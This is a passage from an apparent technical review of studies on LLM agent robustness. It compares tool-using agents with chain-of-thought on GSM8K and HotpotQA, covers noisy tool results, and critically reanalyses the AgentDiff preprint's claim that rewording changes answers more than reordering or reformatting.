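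| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 83.8% | 84.2% | 84.6% | 82.6% |

The noisy columns are averages over the four noisy versions. (For HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B had to match the listed answer exactly, while the other two models only had to include it.)

The agent did about as badly on clean GSM8K questions as on noisy ones, although Zhang and colleagues present its poor results as a weakness under noise. With noise, the agent lost 2 points with one model and gained slightly with the other two, while chain-of-thought lost 3 to 7 points. The agent therefore trailed chain-of-thought by more on clean questions than on noisy ones for all three models. With GPT-4.1 mini, the gap was 17.8 points on clean questions and 13.2 on noisy ones.

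The agent using Qwen3-4B already failed almost half of the clean problems, so distraction could turn fewer correct answers into wrong ones. The result therefore doesn't show that a calculator protects an agent from distraction.

On HotpotQA, the two approaches had almost the same accuracy. Noise lowered accuracy by no more than 3 points, and with 357 questions, each clean score has a standard error of about 2 points.

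Chain-of-thought and the agent again had similar accuracy but differed on some individual questions. Across the 1,785 HotpotQA runs with GPT-4.1 mini, the published counts imply that chain-of-thought alone was right in about 90 cases and the agent alone in about 79. Exactly one of them was therefore right in 9.5% of cases, though their accuracy differed by only 0.6 points. Ordinary variation between runs could account for much of this disagreement.

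### What the tools cost and what they add

To find out why the agent did worse, Zhang and colleagues built it up from chain-of-thought in stages. They first changed only the prompt format, then added tools that returned nothing useful, and finally made the tools work. In three further tests of the complete agent, they replaced every tool result with the correct final answer, supplied evidence without noise, or allowed only one round of tool calls.

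The table gives accuracy averaged over the clean and noisy versions.

| Condition | GSM8K, GPT-4.1 mini | GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 mini | HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 90.7% | 85.4% | 91.4% | 87.1% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| Tool format, no tools | 86.8% | 84.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% | 70.9% | 84.0% |
| Tools that do nothing | 48.8% | 30.6% | 50.9% | 84.9% | 56.7% | 82.1% |
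| Working tools | 76.6% | 52.1% | 75.8% | 86.4% | 72.3% | 83.0% |
| Tools return the answer | 82.2% | 89.2% | 93.4% | 91.7% | 93.1% | 90.7% |
| Clean evidence | 76.0% | 52.5% | 79.7% | 86.7% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| One round of calls | 72.9% | 47.7% | 75.9% | 86.2% | 70.0% | 83.2% |

They divide the gap between the agent and chain-of-thought into three parts:

agent − chain-of-thought = format effect + protocol effect + tool effect

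Each part is the change from one stage to the next. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the format lowered the score by 0.6 points, the tool-calling protocol lowered it by 54.2, and working tools raised it by 21.4, for a net loss of 33.4 points. Zhang and colleagues call the loss from the protocol a "tool-use tax".

The 54.2-point loss probably overstates how much calling tools itself hurts performance. The agent was told to use the calculator for all arithmetic and not to compute anything in its head. If the calculator does nothing, an agent that follows those instructions can't work out even 3 × 12. An agent with a working calculator doesn't have that problem.

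Comparing a model with working tools to the same model using the same format without tools avoids this problem. On GSM8K, adding a working calculator lowered accuracy by 32.8 points for Qwen3-4B, 10.2 for GPT-4.1 mini and 2.8 for Qwen3-32B. Most of Qwen3-32B's total loss came from the format, which alone lowered its accuracy by 12.8 points. On HotpotQA, adding working tools changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +1.4 points.

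The agent's most common failure on GSM8K was stopping too early, which accounted for 51% to 70% of its errors, depending on the model. In the baker's problem, for example, an agent might ask for 3 × 12 − 20, receive 16 and submit that without halving it. Chain-of-thought solved at least 70% of the GSM8K cases that the agent failed, so the models were usually capable of solving them.

The same comparison suggests that the calculator helped so little because chain-of-thought could usually solve the same problems without it. When the agent succeeded with a working calculator but failed with a useless one, chain-of-thought had also succeeded in 90% to 95% of cases. On HotpotQA, the figure was 88% for Qwen3-4B but 67% and 56% for the two stronger models, which suggests that tools sometimes helped where chain-of-thought failed. However, this happened in fewer than 30 of the 1,785 runs for each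 of the stronger models.

The Qwen models' accuracy rose a great deal when the tool returned the correct final answer. This is much more help than a perfect calculator would give, because a calculator gives the right result only if the agent enters the right calculation. Even so, GPT-4.1 mini got only 82.2% on GSM8K. It may have used the final answer as an intermediate result. For instance, if it entered 3 × 12 and the tool returned 8, it might have gone on to subtract 20. Its accuracy was lowest, at 76.4%, with restated evidence, where it also made the most tool calls.

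### A check before the agent answers

Zhang and colleagues also tried to stop the agent from finishing too early. They trained G-STEP, a small neural network that runs when the agent is about to submit an answer. It estimates the probability that the agent should continue, using features such as the number of calls so far and the last tool result. If the probability is at least 5%, the agent has to check its evidence and make another tool call. A second version also has the agent reason in words first.

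On GSM8K questions not used in training, G-STEP raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.6% to 69.1%, and to 74.9% with the added reasoning. This recovered about three quarters of the gap to chain-of-thought. The better version recovered 23% of the gap for Qwen3-32B and 5% for GPT-4.1 mini.

There was little accuracy to recover on HotpotQA. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 73.2% to 75.0% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 86.4% to 87.0%, while Qwen3-32B's fell slightly. With 179 test questions, changes this small could easily be due to chance.

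A threshold of 5% probably makes the agent continue often, so part of the gain on GSM8K may come from having a second attempt. An agent that always had to check once would also get that part of the gain. In every case, chain-of-thought was still more accurate than the agent with either version of the check.

### Irrelevant text in the evidence

HotpotQA questions already come with eight distractor paragraphs, so adding more irrelevant text increases an existing difficulty. Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant sentences rather than whole paragraphs, and removing those sentences raised the agents' average accuracy on HotpotQA by only 0.2 to 2.1 points. Current models seem to ignore most such text.

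Sentences about similar people or events may be an exception when the agent searches. They lowered the Qwen3-32B agent's accuracy from 84.6% to 80.1% and the Qwen3-4B agent's from 74.5% to 70.9%. With chain-of-thought, Qwen3-32B gained about a point and Qwen3-4B lost less than two. GPT-4.1 mini was unaffected with either method. A search that returns a similar person, like Pavel Orn, would produce this pattern, but the Qwen3-32B agent's 4.5-point loss is only 16 questions, and a repeated run might give a different result.

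Adding a whole paragraph could do more harm. If it described another novel called *The Salt Ledger*, it might support a second correct answer to the question. Researchers therefore need to check added paragraphs as carefully as paraphrases.

### When the tools fail

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of faulty tool results. A language model altered the results, using a prompt designed to lower the performance of OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. On HotpotQA, the tools could return wrong facts, an error message, incomplete text, misleading hints or a lot of useless text. The table shows average scores and standard deviations over four runs.

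| Model | Normal | Wrong facts | Failed calls | Incomplete | Misleading | Extra text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.33 ± 0.04 | 0.29 ± 0.01 | 0.30 ± 0.06 | 0.29 ± 0.04 | 0.29 ± 0.04 | 0.29 ± 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.35 ± 0.03 | 0.32 ± 0.02 | 0.23 ± 0.06 | 0.33 ± 0.04 | 0.36 ± 0.06 | 0.35 ± 0.06 |
| Qwen3-Max, thinking | 0.43 ± 0.01 | 0.33 ± 0.02 | 0.14 ± 0.06 | 0.41 ± 0.01 | 0.36 ± 0.04 | 0.43 ± 0.06 |
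| GLM-4.6 | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 0.37 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.02 | 0.40 ± 0.04 | 0.43 ± 0.01 | 0.41 ± 0.08 |
| GLM-4.6, thinking | 0.45 ± 0.04 | 0.34 ± 0.02 | 0.26 ± 0.03 | 0.39 ± 0.01 | 0.39 ± 0.08 | 0.40 ± 0.06 |

Failed calls did the most damage, lowering the average score across all 14 models with HotpotQA results from 0.35 to 0.20. Wrong facts lowered it to 0.29, and each of the other faults lowered it to about 0.33.

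The standard deviations show which changes are too large to be ordinary variation. Failed calls lowered GLM-4.6's score by 0.36, almost six times the combined standard deviation of √(0.06² + 0.02²), or 0.06. GPT-4.1's drop of 0.03 is less than half its combined standard deviation of 0.07 and could easily be chance. Most changes from extra text could also easily be chance, which fits the small effect of irrelevant sentences in Zhang and colleagues' study.

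GPT-4.1 may have answered from memory when its search failed, while GLM-4.6 may have given up or kept trying, but we can't tell from the scores alone. GLM-4.6 scored 0.26 with extended reasoning turned on and 0.05 without it, so its collapse depended at least partly on that setting.

Some of the figures may be unreliable. A standard deviation of 0.08 is surprisingly large for repeated runs on hundreds of questions. In the results for a second multi-hop benchmark, three models have identical scores in every column, which looks like a copying error.

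Wang and colleagues left the HotpotQA questions unchanged, so their results don't measure sensitivity to phrasing. If a search for *The Salt Ledger* returns "service unavailable", the agent lacks the evidence it needs, and a wrong answer doesn't show how it would handle a question that used "novelist" instead of "author".

They did alter users' messages in two other benchmarks, where agents handle tasks such as airline bookings. On one of these, GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.81 to 0.72 with altered messages and to 0.61 with faulty tools. But the altered messages included contradictions, changes of topic and missing details, so these results don't measure the effect of rewording a message without changing its meaning.

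For most of the models tested, faults in the middle of a run did more harm than faults at the beginning or end. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents are more cautious early on and later build on what they have already accepted. If so, an agent would be more likely to recover from seeing Orn's article in its first search than from seeing it several steps later. Mehta's results are evidence against this, because Llama was less accurate on questions where its runs diverged early, though those questions may have been harder.

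### Do tools make an agent more sensitive to wording?

Changing a question's wording can change the answer by changing the evidence a system retrieves. The best evidence for this comes from the system that searched only once, where separate searches added 9 points of disagreement on HotpotQA. That result involves one small model, and a stronger agent that could search again might correct many of those errors.

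The comparison between chain-of-thought and function calling doesn't establish whether tool use makes models more sensitive to rewording, because every question kept its original wording and the agent already had the evidence in its prompt. Its HotpotQA results give no clear sign that tools made the models more sensitive to irrelevant text. On GSM8K the agent was less accurate, but that doesn't necessarily mean it was more sensitive.

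A direct test would give both kinds of agent the same original and reworded questions and run each version several times to account for variation between runs. *AgentDiff* compares both kinds of agent on altered questions and estimates a coefficient for ReAct, but researchers would also need its agents' trajectories to tell whether a changed answer began with a different search. They could then rerun the reworded question with the documents from the original run. If the agent returned to "Trieste", the search would have caused the error. If it still answered "Graz", the error would have come from how the model used the evidence.

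## Does rewording change answers more than reordering or reformatting? The AgentDiff study

*AgentDiff*, a 2026 preprint, tests changes in wording and layout on the same questions from GSM8K, MATH and HotpotQA, and runs every model both as a chain-of-thought agent and as a ReAct agent. Its main finding is that rewording a question changes an agent's answer much more often than reordering it, reformatting it or adding irrelevant text. If that is right, standardizing the prompt layout will do little for reliability, because most of the inconsistency comes from how users word their questions.

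The May 2026 version of the preprint and the later version report the same main result, but the May version discloses more about the tests that failed.

### Ten models and five kinds of change

The seven small open models are Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The three larger ones are MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. A cell is one combination of a model, a benchmark and an agent type. Ten models, three benchmarks and two agent types make 60 cells, and a comparison of different rewriting models adds eight, for a total of 68. Each cell has 20 to 50 questions, with an average of only 22.5.

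The researchers altered each question in five ways, which would look roughly like this for the baker's problem.

| Operator | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | A language model rewrites the whole question | "After baking 3 trays of 12 rolls, a baker sells 20 before noon…" |
| Synonyms | A language model replaces two or three common verbs or adjectives | "A baker prepares 3 trays of 12 rolls." |
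| Reordering | A program moves sentences or clauses but leaves the question itself in place | The sales come before the baking. |
| Formatting | A program turns the facts into a list and puts the question on its own line | "• A baker makes 3 trays of 12 rolls." |
| Distractor | A program adds an irrelevant sentence from a fixed list | "The oven is four years old." |

The AgentDiff study calls paraphrases and synonym substitutions meaning-bearing rewrites, because they replace words that carry the content of the question. Reordering, formatting and distractors are presentation changes, which leave the original words in place. All five kinds of change should preserve the answer. On HotpotQA, the program also reordered and reformatted the evidence, so a presentation change there can affect much more text than rewriting the question does.

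The distractors are mild, such as a sentence about an oven that is plainly irrelevant, unlike the clause about five small kiwis in GSM-NoOp. With distractors like the kiwi clause, the presentation changes would probably have altered many more answers. The comparison therefore applies to these five operators and may not hold for rewording and irrelevant text in general.

### How the researchers computed the gap

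Each operator in a cell has its own inconsistency rate, *I*. The gap is the average rate for rewrites minus the average rate for presentation changes:

Δ = (*I*_paraphrase + *I*_synonym)/2 − (*I*_reorder + *I*_format + *I*_distractor)/3

Suppose paraphrases change 40% of the answers, synonyms 30%, reordering 20%, formatting 10% and distractors 15%. The two kinds of rewrite (paraphrases and synonyms) then change 35% on average, and the three presentation changes average 15%, so the gap is 20 points. A negative gap would mean that presentation changes altered more answers on average than rewrites did.

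Paraphrases also change more characters than most presentation changes. To control for this, the researchers sorted all the variants in a cell by edit distance and divided them into ten bins. From each bin they kept equal numbers of rewrites and presentation changes, as many as the scarcer kind allowed, and then recomputed the gap. A bin with only formatting variants would contribute nothing, so the matched comparison probably leaves out most of the mildest edits.

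Matching edits by size barely changed the average gap, which went from 18.90 to 19.69 points. The researchers repeated the matching with size measured by token overlap, embedding distance and change in length, and the average gap stayed between 18.9 and 20.9 points. This is good evidence that rewrites don't change more answers merely because they are larger edits. But it doesn't rule out that the gap comes from changes in meaning, which none of these measures can detect reliably.

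### The headline result and the Qwen models

After matching, rewrites changed answers more often than presentation changes in 64 of the 68 cells. The average gap was 19.69 points. The median was 15.50, down from 18.75 before matching, so a few cells with very large gaps raise the average. The average is 9.58 standard errors above zero, but this figure treats the cells as independent. They aren't, because they come from only ten models, and models given the same faulty rewrite could all change their answers. The estimates for single cells are also rough, because with 20 questions, one more changed answer to a rewrite moves the unmatched gap by 2.5 points.

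The two Qwen models have a large influence on the result. Without them, 48 cells remain, exactly six for each of the other eight models, and the average gap falls to 11.10 points. The eight extra cells must therefore all use Qwen models as well, which gives two of the ten models 20 of the 68 cells. If both averages use the same measure, the average gap in those 20 cells is

(68 × 19.69 − 48 × 11.10) / 20 = 40.3 points

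This is more than three times the gap in the other cells. A gap of 40 points means that rewrites changed at least 40% of the answers, which is a lot for models that should find GSM8K fairly easy. The paper doesn't explain why these models differ from the rest. They might have recognised the original questions from their training, which would help only while the wording stayed the same. But a larger Qwen model that the researchers tested separately had almost no gap, and it would probably have had the same advantage.

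The direction of the result is consistent across the remaining models. At least 44 of their 48 gaps must be positive, because the Qwen cells can account for at most 20 of the 64 positive gaps. The gaps vary in size, averaging 11.6 points for Mistral 7B and 2.9 for Gemma 2 9B.

### Chain-of-thought and ReAct

The researchers also ran a regression to find which features of a cell are associated with a larger gap. ReAct cells had a gap 1.25 points smaller than chain-of-thought cells (P = 0.63), which implies a standard error of about 2.6 points and a 95% interval from roughly −6 to +4 points. The result therefore makes a large difference between the two agent types unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

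The coefficient compares the gaps, not how often the agents changed their answers. If ReAct agents changed their answers 10 percentage points more often than chain-of-thought agents under all five operators, the two groups' gaps would be equal and the coefficient would be zero. So the result doesn't settle whether tools make an agent more sensitive to wording. That would require comparing the inconsistency rates themselves.

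### Drift in the rewrites

Qwen2.5 3B wrote the paraphrases and synonym substitutions, while fixed rules produced the presentation changes. Unintended changes in meaning are therefore mainly a risk in the rewrites. Reordering can also change a question's meaning, which would narrow the gap between the effects of rewording and presentation changes.

The researchers told the model to keep all names, numbers and units, and a program discarded outputs that were empty, unchanged, or suspiciously short or long. After two failed retries, the program replaced words by a fixed rule instead. Qwen2.5 7B then compared each rewrite with the original and the reference answer, and accepted it if a correct solution would give the same answer.

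Both of these Qwen models are also among the ten models tested, and both are small for this task, which Qwen3 4B did rather poorly in *InfiniteScienceGym*. The judge in *AgentDiff* must have removed some of the faulty rewrites, but no person seems to have checked how many remained. According to the ethics statement in the May version, language models did all the writing and judging.

We can roughly estimate how much drift would produce the gap by assuming that faithful rewrites and presentation changes both alter 20% of answers, and that a drifted rewrite always alters the answer. If a share *d* of the rewrites has drifted, the gap is 0.8*d*. A gap of 11.10 points would therefore require 14% of the accepted rewrites to have drifted, and a gap of 19.69 points would require 25%. The smaller share is quite possible, given how much accuracy fell on HotpotQA when the rewriting model didn't have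 the reference answer.

Drift would also explain why the gap is positive in nearly every cell. If many of the models received the same faulty rewrites, they would tend to change their answers on the same questions. So although the researchers present agreement across model families as a strength of the result, it doesn't help distinguish fragile models from faulty questions.

Drift in meaning alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 20 points or more on GSM8K. As a chain-of-thought agent on that benchmark, the larger Qwen model changed its answer after only 9.2% of the rewrites. Qwen2.5 3B presumably wrote these rewrites too, since the researchers kept the rest of the procedure the same. If a quarter of them had asked a different question, a capable model should have changed its answer more often, unless it overlooked most of the changes in meaning. The figure doesn't apply to HotpotQA, where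 a word such as "nationality" can drift without any number changing.

### A second judge and other rewriting models

The researchers had MiMo-V2.5-Pro repeat 1,486 of the Qwen judge's decisions. These decisions were probably about whether answers matched, because they covered all five operators and the Qwen judge had checked only rewrites for equivalence. If so, the audit tested the scoring but not whether the questions had changed in meaning.

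They measured agreement between the judges with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa between the two judges was 0.50. If each judge accepted 70% of cases, for example, they would agree on 58% of cases by chance, and a kappa of 0.50 would mean they agreed on 79%.

Kappa was almost the same for rewrites (0.50) and presentation changes (0.51), which the researchers take as a sign that the disagreements were random. Random mistakes would shrink the measured gap in answer changes between the two. If a judge swapped "same" and "different" in 10% of cases, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 16. But equal kappas don't rule out a bias, because kappa doesn't measure the direction of disagreement. If rewording also changed how models phrased a correct answer, a strict judge would wrongly count more changes after rewrites than after presentation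 changes.

With MiMo's decisions, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 cells (56%). Each cell had only about 41 decisions, so many of these gaps are imprecise. Even so, if both judges' mistakes were random, as the researchers believe, a true average gap of 11 to 20 points should have produced a positive gap in roughly 80 to 90% of cells. This is one of the strongest reasons to doubt the size of the headline figure.

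They also repeated eight cells with other models writing the rewrites. The gaps correlated at 0.79 when Qwen2.5 14B replaced Qwen2.5 3B, but at only 0.34 when MiMo did. The May version concludes that switching models within the Qwen family preserves the order of the cells, while switching to another family destroys it. Eight cells are too few to support such a sharp contrast. The 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.8 for the correlation of 0.34, and from about 0.2 to 1.0 for the correlation of 0.79. The gaps with MiMo and Qwen2.5 14B also correlated fairly well with each other, at 0.65.

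Still, the gap in a particular cell clearly depends partly on who wrote the rewrites. It would be more informative to know how a different writer changes the average gap, since a gap that shrank with a stronger writer would suggest drift. Correlations can't show this, because they would stay the same if every gap were halved.

### The missing repeat-run baseline

*AgentDiff* reports no repeat-run baseline, so its inconsistency rates include ordinary variation between runs. This variation affects the gap between the two kinds of change much less than it affects the rates themselves. If 10% of answers would have changed anyway, both rates include roughly that amount, and most of it cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. Random variation also tends to shrink the gap, so the true gap may be slightly larger than the measured one.

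The presentation changes also serve as a control for the effect of making any edit, and after matching they are close to the size-matched controls that *Compared to What?* recommends. This is an advantage over studies that report only how often paraphrases changed the answer.

### An eleventh model

In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers claimed that the gap grew steadily with a model's accuracy. To test this, they ran Qwen2.5 14B, which was not among the original ten models, on 200 questions per cell. These results are much more precise than the main panel's because each cell has more questions.

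The AgentDiff study predicted a positive gap for capable models on GSM8K and HotpotQA, and little or no gap for weak models or on MATH. It left out mid-ability models on GSM8K and HotpotQA. The study calls this division pre-registered because the researchers fixed it before looking at the new results, but they had already seen the results for the original models.

| Cells | Gap predicted | No gap predicted |
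|---|---|---|
| Original panel | +13.0 points (12 cells, 10 positive) | −1.6 points (16 cells, 4 positive) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +1.08 points (4 cells, 3 positive) | +0.38 points (2 cells, 1 positive) |
| Both together | +10.0 points (16 cells, 13 positive) | −1.4 points (18 cells, 5 positive) |

The new model's gap averaged 1.08 points over the four cells where the researchers had predicted a gap, and 0.84 points over all six. In the chain-of-thought cell on GSM8K, presentation changes altered more answers than rewrites did (11.3% against 9.2%). The standard error of that cell's gap is about 2 points. If the other cells are similar, the four-cell average has a standard error of about 1 point, so 1.08 can't be distinguished from zero. A positive gap in three of the four cells is also unremarkable, since four coin tosses give at least three heads 31% of the time.

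The pooled comparison is highly significant (P = 0.00096), but nearly all of the evidence comes from the original panel. The panel alone had a P value of about 0.0006, so adding the new model slightly weakened the evidence. The panel's results also can't be used to confirm the prediction if the division was based on them.

The May version says the result replicates the direction of the effect but not its size, and attributes the small gap to the model's high ability. That explanation is reasonable, since a model that is nearly always right has little room to change its answers. But the result also limits the claim that the gap is a feature of capable models, because the one capable model with large cells barely showed it.

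In AgentDiff, presentation changes altered only 0.3% of the model's chain-of-thought answers on MATH, compared with 11.3% on GSM8K, which is hard to understand because MATH is the harder benchmark. In Xu and colleagues' control experiment, repeating the same MATH problems changed far more than 0.3% of Qwen3-8B's results. Either AgentDiff's runs were exceptionally repeatable or its scoring missed some of the changes.

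### Figures that don't fit together

The table for the eleventh model conflicts with the headline result. In its row for the original panel, only 14 of the 28 gaps are positive. But across all 68 cells, only 4 gaps are zero or negative with matching and 5 without it, so the 28 cells can't be a subset of the 68 that uses the same data and measure. The 28 gaps also have a much lower average, about 4.7 points. They may come from an earlier round of experiments or have been scored differently, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

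Other figures in the May version have the same problem. One statistical test on the pooled cells uses 42 cells, although the pooled set has 34, and 17 of the 42 gaps are not positive. The extra eight may be the cells with models of medium ability. The researchers also built a tool that predicts the gap for a new agent. It got the sign right 72.2% of the time, no better than a baseline that always predicts the average. Since the average is positive, that baseline always guesses "positive", which would be right for 94% of the 68 cells.

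The run counts are also inconsistent. With one variant per operator, 1,530 original questions would give at most 7,650 variants, but the paper reports about 11,150. For Qwen2.5 14B, it reports 1,200 originals and 6,000 variants but only 1,800 trajectories, although running each question once would produce 7,200.

There seem to be at least two sets of results, one where nearly every cell has a positive gap and another where about half do. The headline finding may still be right, but readers can't tell which set is more accurate without recomputing the figures from the trajectories, which the researchers have released for reviewers.

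### What changed inside the trajectories

The researchers also compared Qwen2.5 14B's steps on the original and altered questions to see where a change in wording first had an effect. They made four predictions about how rewrites would compare with presentation changes.

| Prediction about rewrites | Result |
|---|---|
| The run departs from the original earlier | It departed 0.156 steps later |
| The agent recovers less often | It recovered in 2.4% of runs, against 2.0% (not significant) |
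| More of the later steps are different | 0.167 more steps differed |
| The thoughts become less similar | Similarity was 0.056 lower at step 2 and 0.093 lower at step 3 |

At step 1, the agent's thoughts were about as similar to the originals after a rewrite as after a presentation change, and its first action was usually the same as for the original question. From step 2 onward, its thoughts were less similar to the originals after a rewrite than after a presentation change. The researchers call this pattern stealth divergence.

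AgentDiff measures how far a departure spreads by starting at the first step that differs and counting the consecutive steps that match nothing later in the original run. A one-step detour counts as one step, while every remaining step counts if the agent never returns to its original path. An increase of 0.167 steps is, on average, one additional step in every six runs. This effect is small, and the P value is tiny because the study has so many runs.

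Part of the drop in similarity may come from vocabulary alone. If a question says "buns" instead of "rolls", the agent's thoughts will probably say "buns" too, and a measure that compares words will give a lower similarity score even if the reasoning is identical. Vocabulary can't easily explain why step 1 showed no clear difference, since an agent often restates the question there. But many first thoughts may be brief plans that contain few of the question's words.

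The May version says the process "silently corrupts intermediate thought content", which is stronger language than the final answers support. For this model, rewrites and presentation changes altered answers about equally often, with a gap of 0.84 points. Its thoughts took a different form after a rewrite, but this rarely led to a different answer. To link changes in thoughts to changes in answers, the researchers would have to show the same pattern in a model with a large gap and check whether answers changed in the runs where thoughts diverged most.

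The pattern also differs from the one Mehta found in repeated runs of the same question, where Llama's runs usually diverged within the first two steps. A rewrite that doesn't change the first search may do less damage than ordinary variation between runs that does.

### How the later version differs

In the May version, the researchers retract their claims that rewrites make a run depart from the original earlier and that agents recover from rewrites less often. They also retract the claim that the gap grows steadily with accuracy, and a claim about task structure. For the task-structure claim, they had compared problems with several routes to the answer to problems with only one, and found no significant difference on any of the three benchmarks.

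The conclusion of the May version states that the gap "does not survive every test" and lists the failures. One was a wild cluster bootstrap, a test that allows for similarity among cells from the same model or family. According to the paper's list of limitations, a regression coefficient for problems with several routes failed this test, not the overall gap, so the conclusion is worded more harshly than it needed to be.

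The later version moves the second judge and the comparison of rewriting models to an appendix. Its abstract includes the pooled P value and the fact that three of four new cells were positive, but omits the average gap of 1.08 points. The abstract and introduction also present the trajectory results as one coherent pattern, in which the first action stays the same and the effect comes later. In May, this later effect had counted against a prediction. A failed prediction can lead to a better idea, but the new idea needs to be tested on new data.

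### Evidence from other tasks

Jiang and Zhai (2026) avoid both drift and the lack of a baseline in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave models a list of facts such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked a yes-or-no question about two of the people. A program then reworded the facts by a fixed rule, so that this one became "Bob is behind Amy", which means the same thing. They also sent the original prompt a second time, unchanged. The table shows how often a model gave the same answer as it had to the original prompt, for lists of 4 to 1,024 people.

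| Change to the prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 93.7% |
| Facts in a different order | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| A quarter of the facts reworded | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| Half of the facts reworded | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| All of the facts reworded | 80.2% | 81.4% |

Beyond the repeat-run baseline, reordering changed 3.8% of GPT-4.1's answers and 2.6% of GPT-5's, while full rewording changed 16.2% and 12.3%. The gaps, 12.4 and 9.7 points, are close to the 11.10 points that *AgentDiff* reports without the Qwen models. Since these rewrites can't have drifted in meaning, a gap of that size can occur without faulty questions.

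The figures may be similar by coincidence, because the tasks are very different. Reversing "in front of" also makes a question harder than replacing "makes" with "prepares" does, since the model has to connect the two relations. The choice of words also mattered a good deal. When Jiang and Zhai used "left" and "right" instead of "front" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original form of the puzzles fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81.4% to 86.2%.

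These models also answered with little or no written reasoning, which seems to matter. On puzzles of ordinary length, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to the original and the reworded puzzle in 79.2% of cases without reasoning, 96.0% with low reasoning effort and 99.4% with high effort. On puzzles with 2,048 people, it did so in only 67.0% of cases even at high effort. A similar benefit from reasoning could explain why rewording has so little effect on the more capable agents in other studies.

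An earlier study, *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite ranking for some models. It tested seven models on 19 science and mathematics problems altered in several ways. Reordering the facts markedly worsened the performance of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b. The most robust models' scores varied least when the problem was unchanged or paraphrased.

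This is weak evidence against *AgentDiff*. De Zarzà and colleagues ran each version of a problem once, at a temperature of 0.7, and scored a solution by how closely its text resembled a reference solution. A correct solution in an unusual style could therefore get a low score. They also limited each output to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off the two models before they finished, since both tend to reason at length. A language model did the reordering, so drift could affect the presentation changes here too.

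Brittlebench gives a better reason for caution. It found that extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy far more than paraphrases did, so rewording is not always the more harmful kind of change.

### What the study supports

For small open models, rewording probably does change answers more than reordering or reformatting. The result holds in at least 44 of the 48 cells without Qwen models, it doesn't depend on the size of the edits, and the same order appeared in the experiment with rule-made rewrites, which used a different task. For these models, 11 points is a more sensible estimate of the gap than 19.69, which gives two unusual models almost a third of the weight. But even 11 points may be too high, since drift could account for a large share of it and the second judge found a positive gap in just over half the cells.

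The best estimate for capable models is that rewording changes answers about as much as reordering or reformatting does on these benchmarks. This estimate rests on the only capable model that the researchers tested on 200 questions per cell. A developer who uses such a model has little reason to expect more trouble from paraphrases than from layout changes. The study also gives no reason to prefer either chain-of-thought or ReAct for stability.

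The easiest way to improve the estimate would be to have people read a random sample of the accepted rewrites. In a sample of 200, a drift rate of 14% would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell whether faulty questions could explain most of the gap or only a small part of it.
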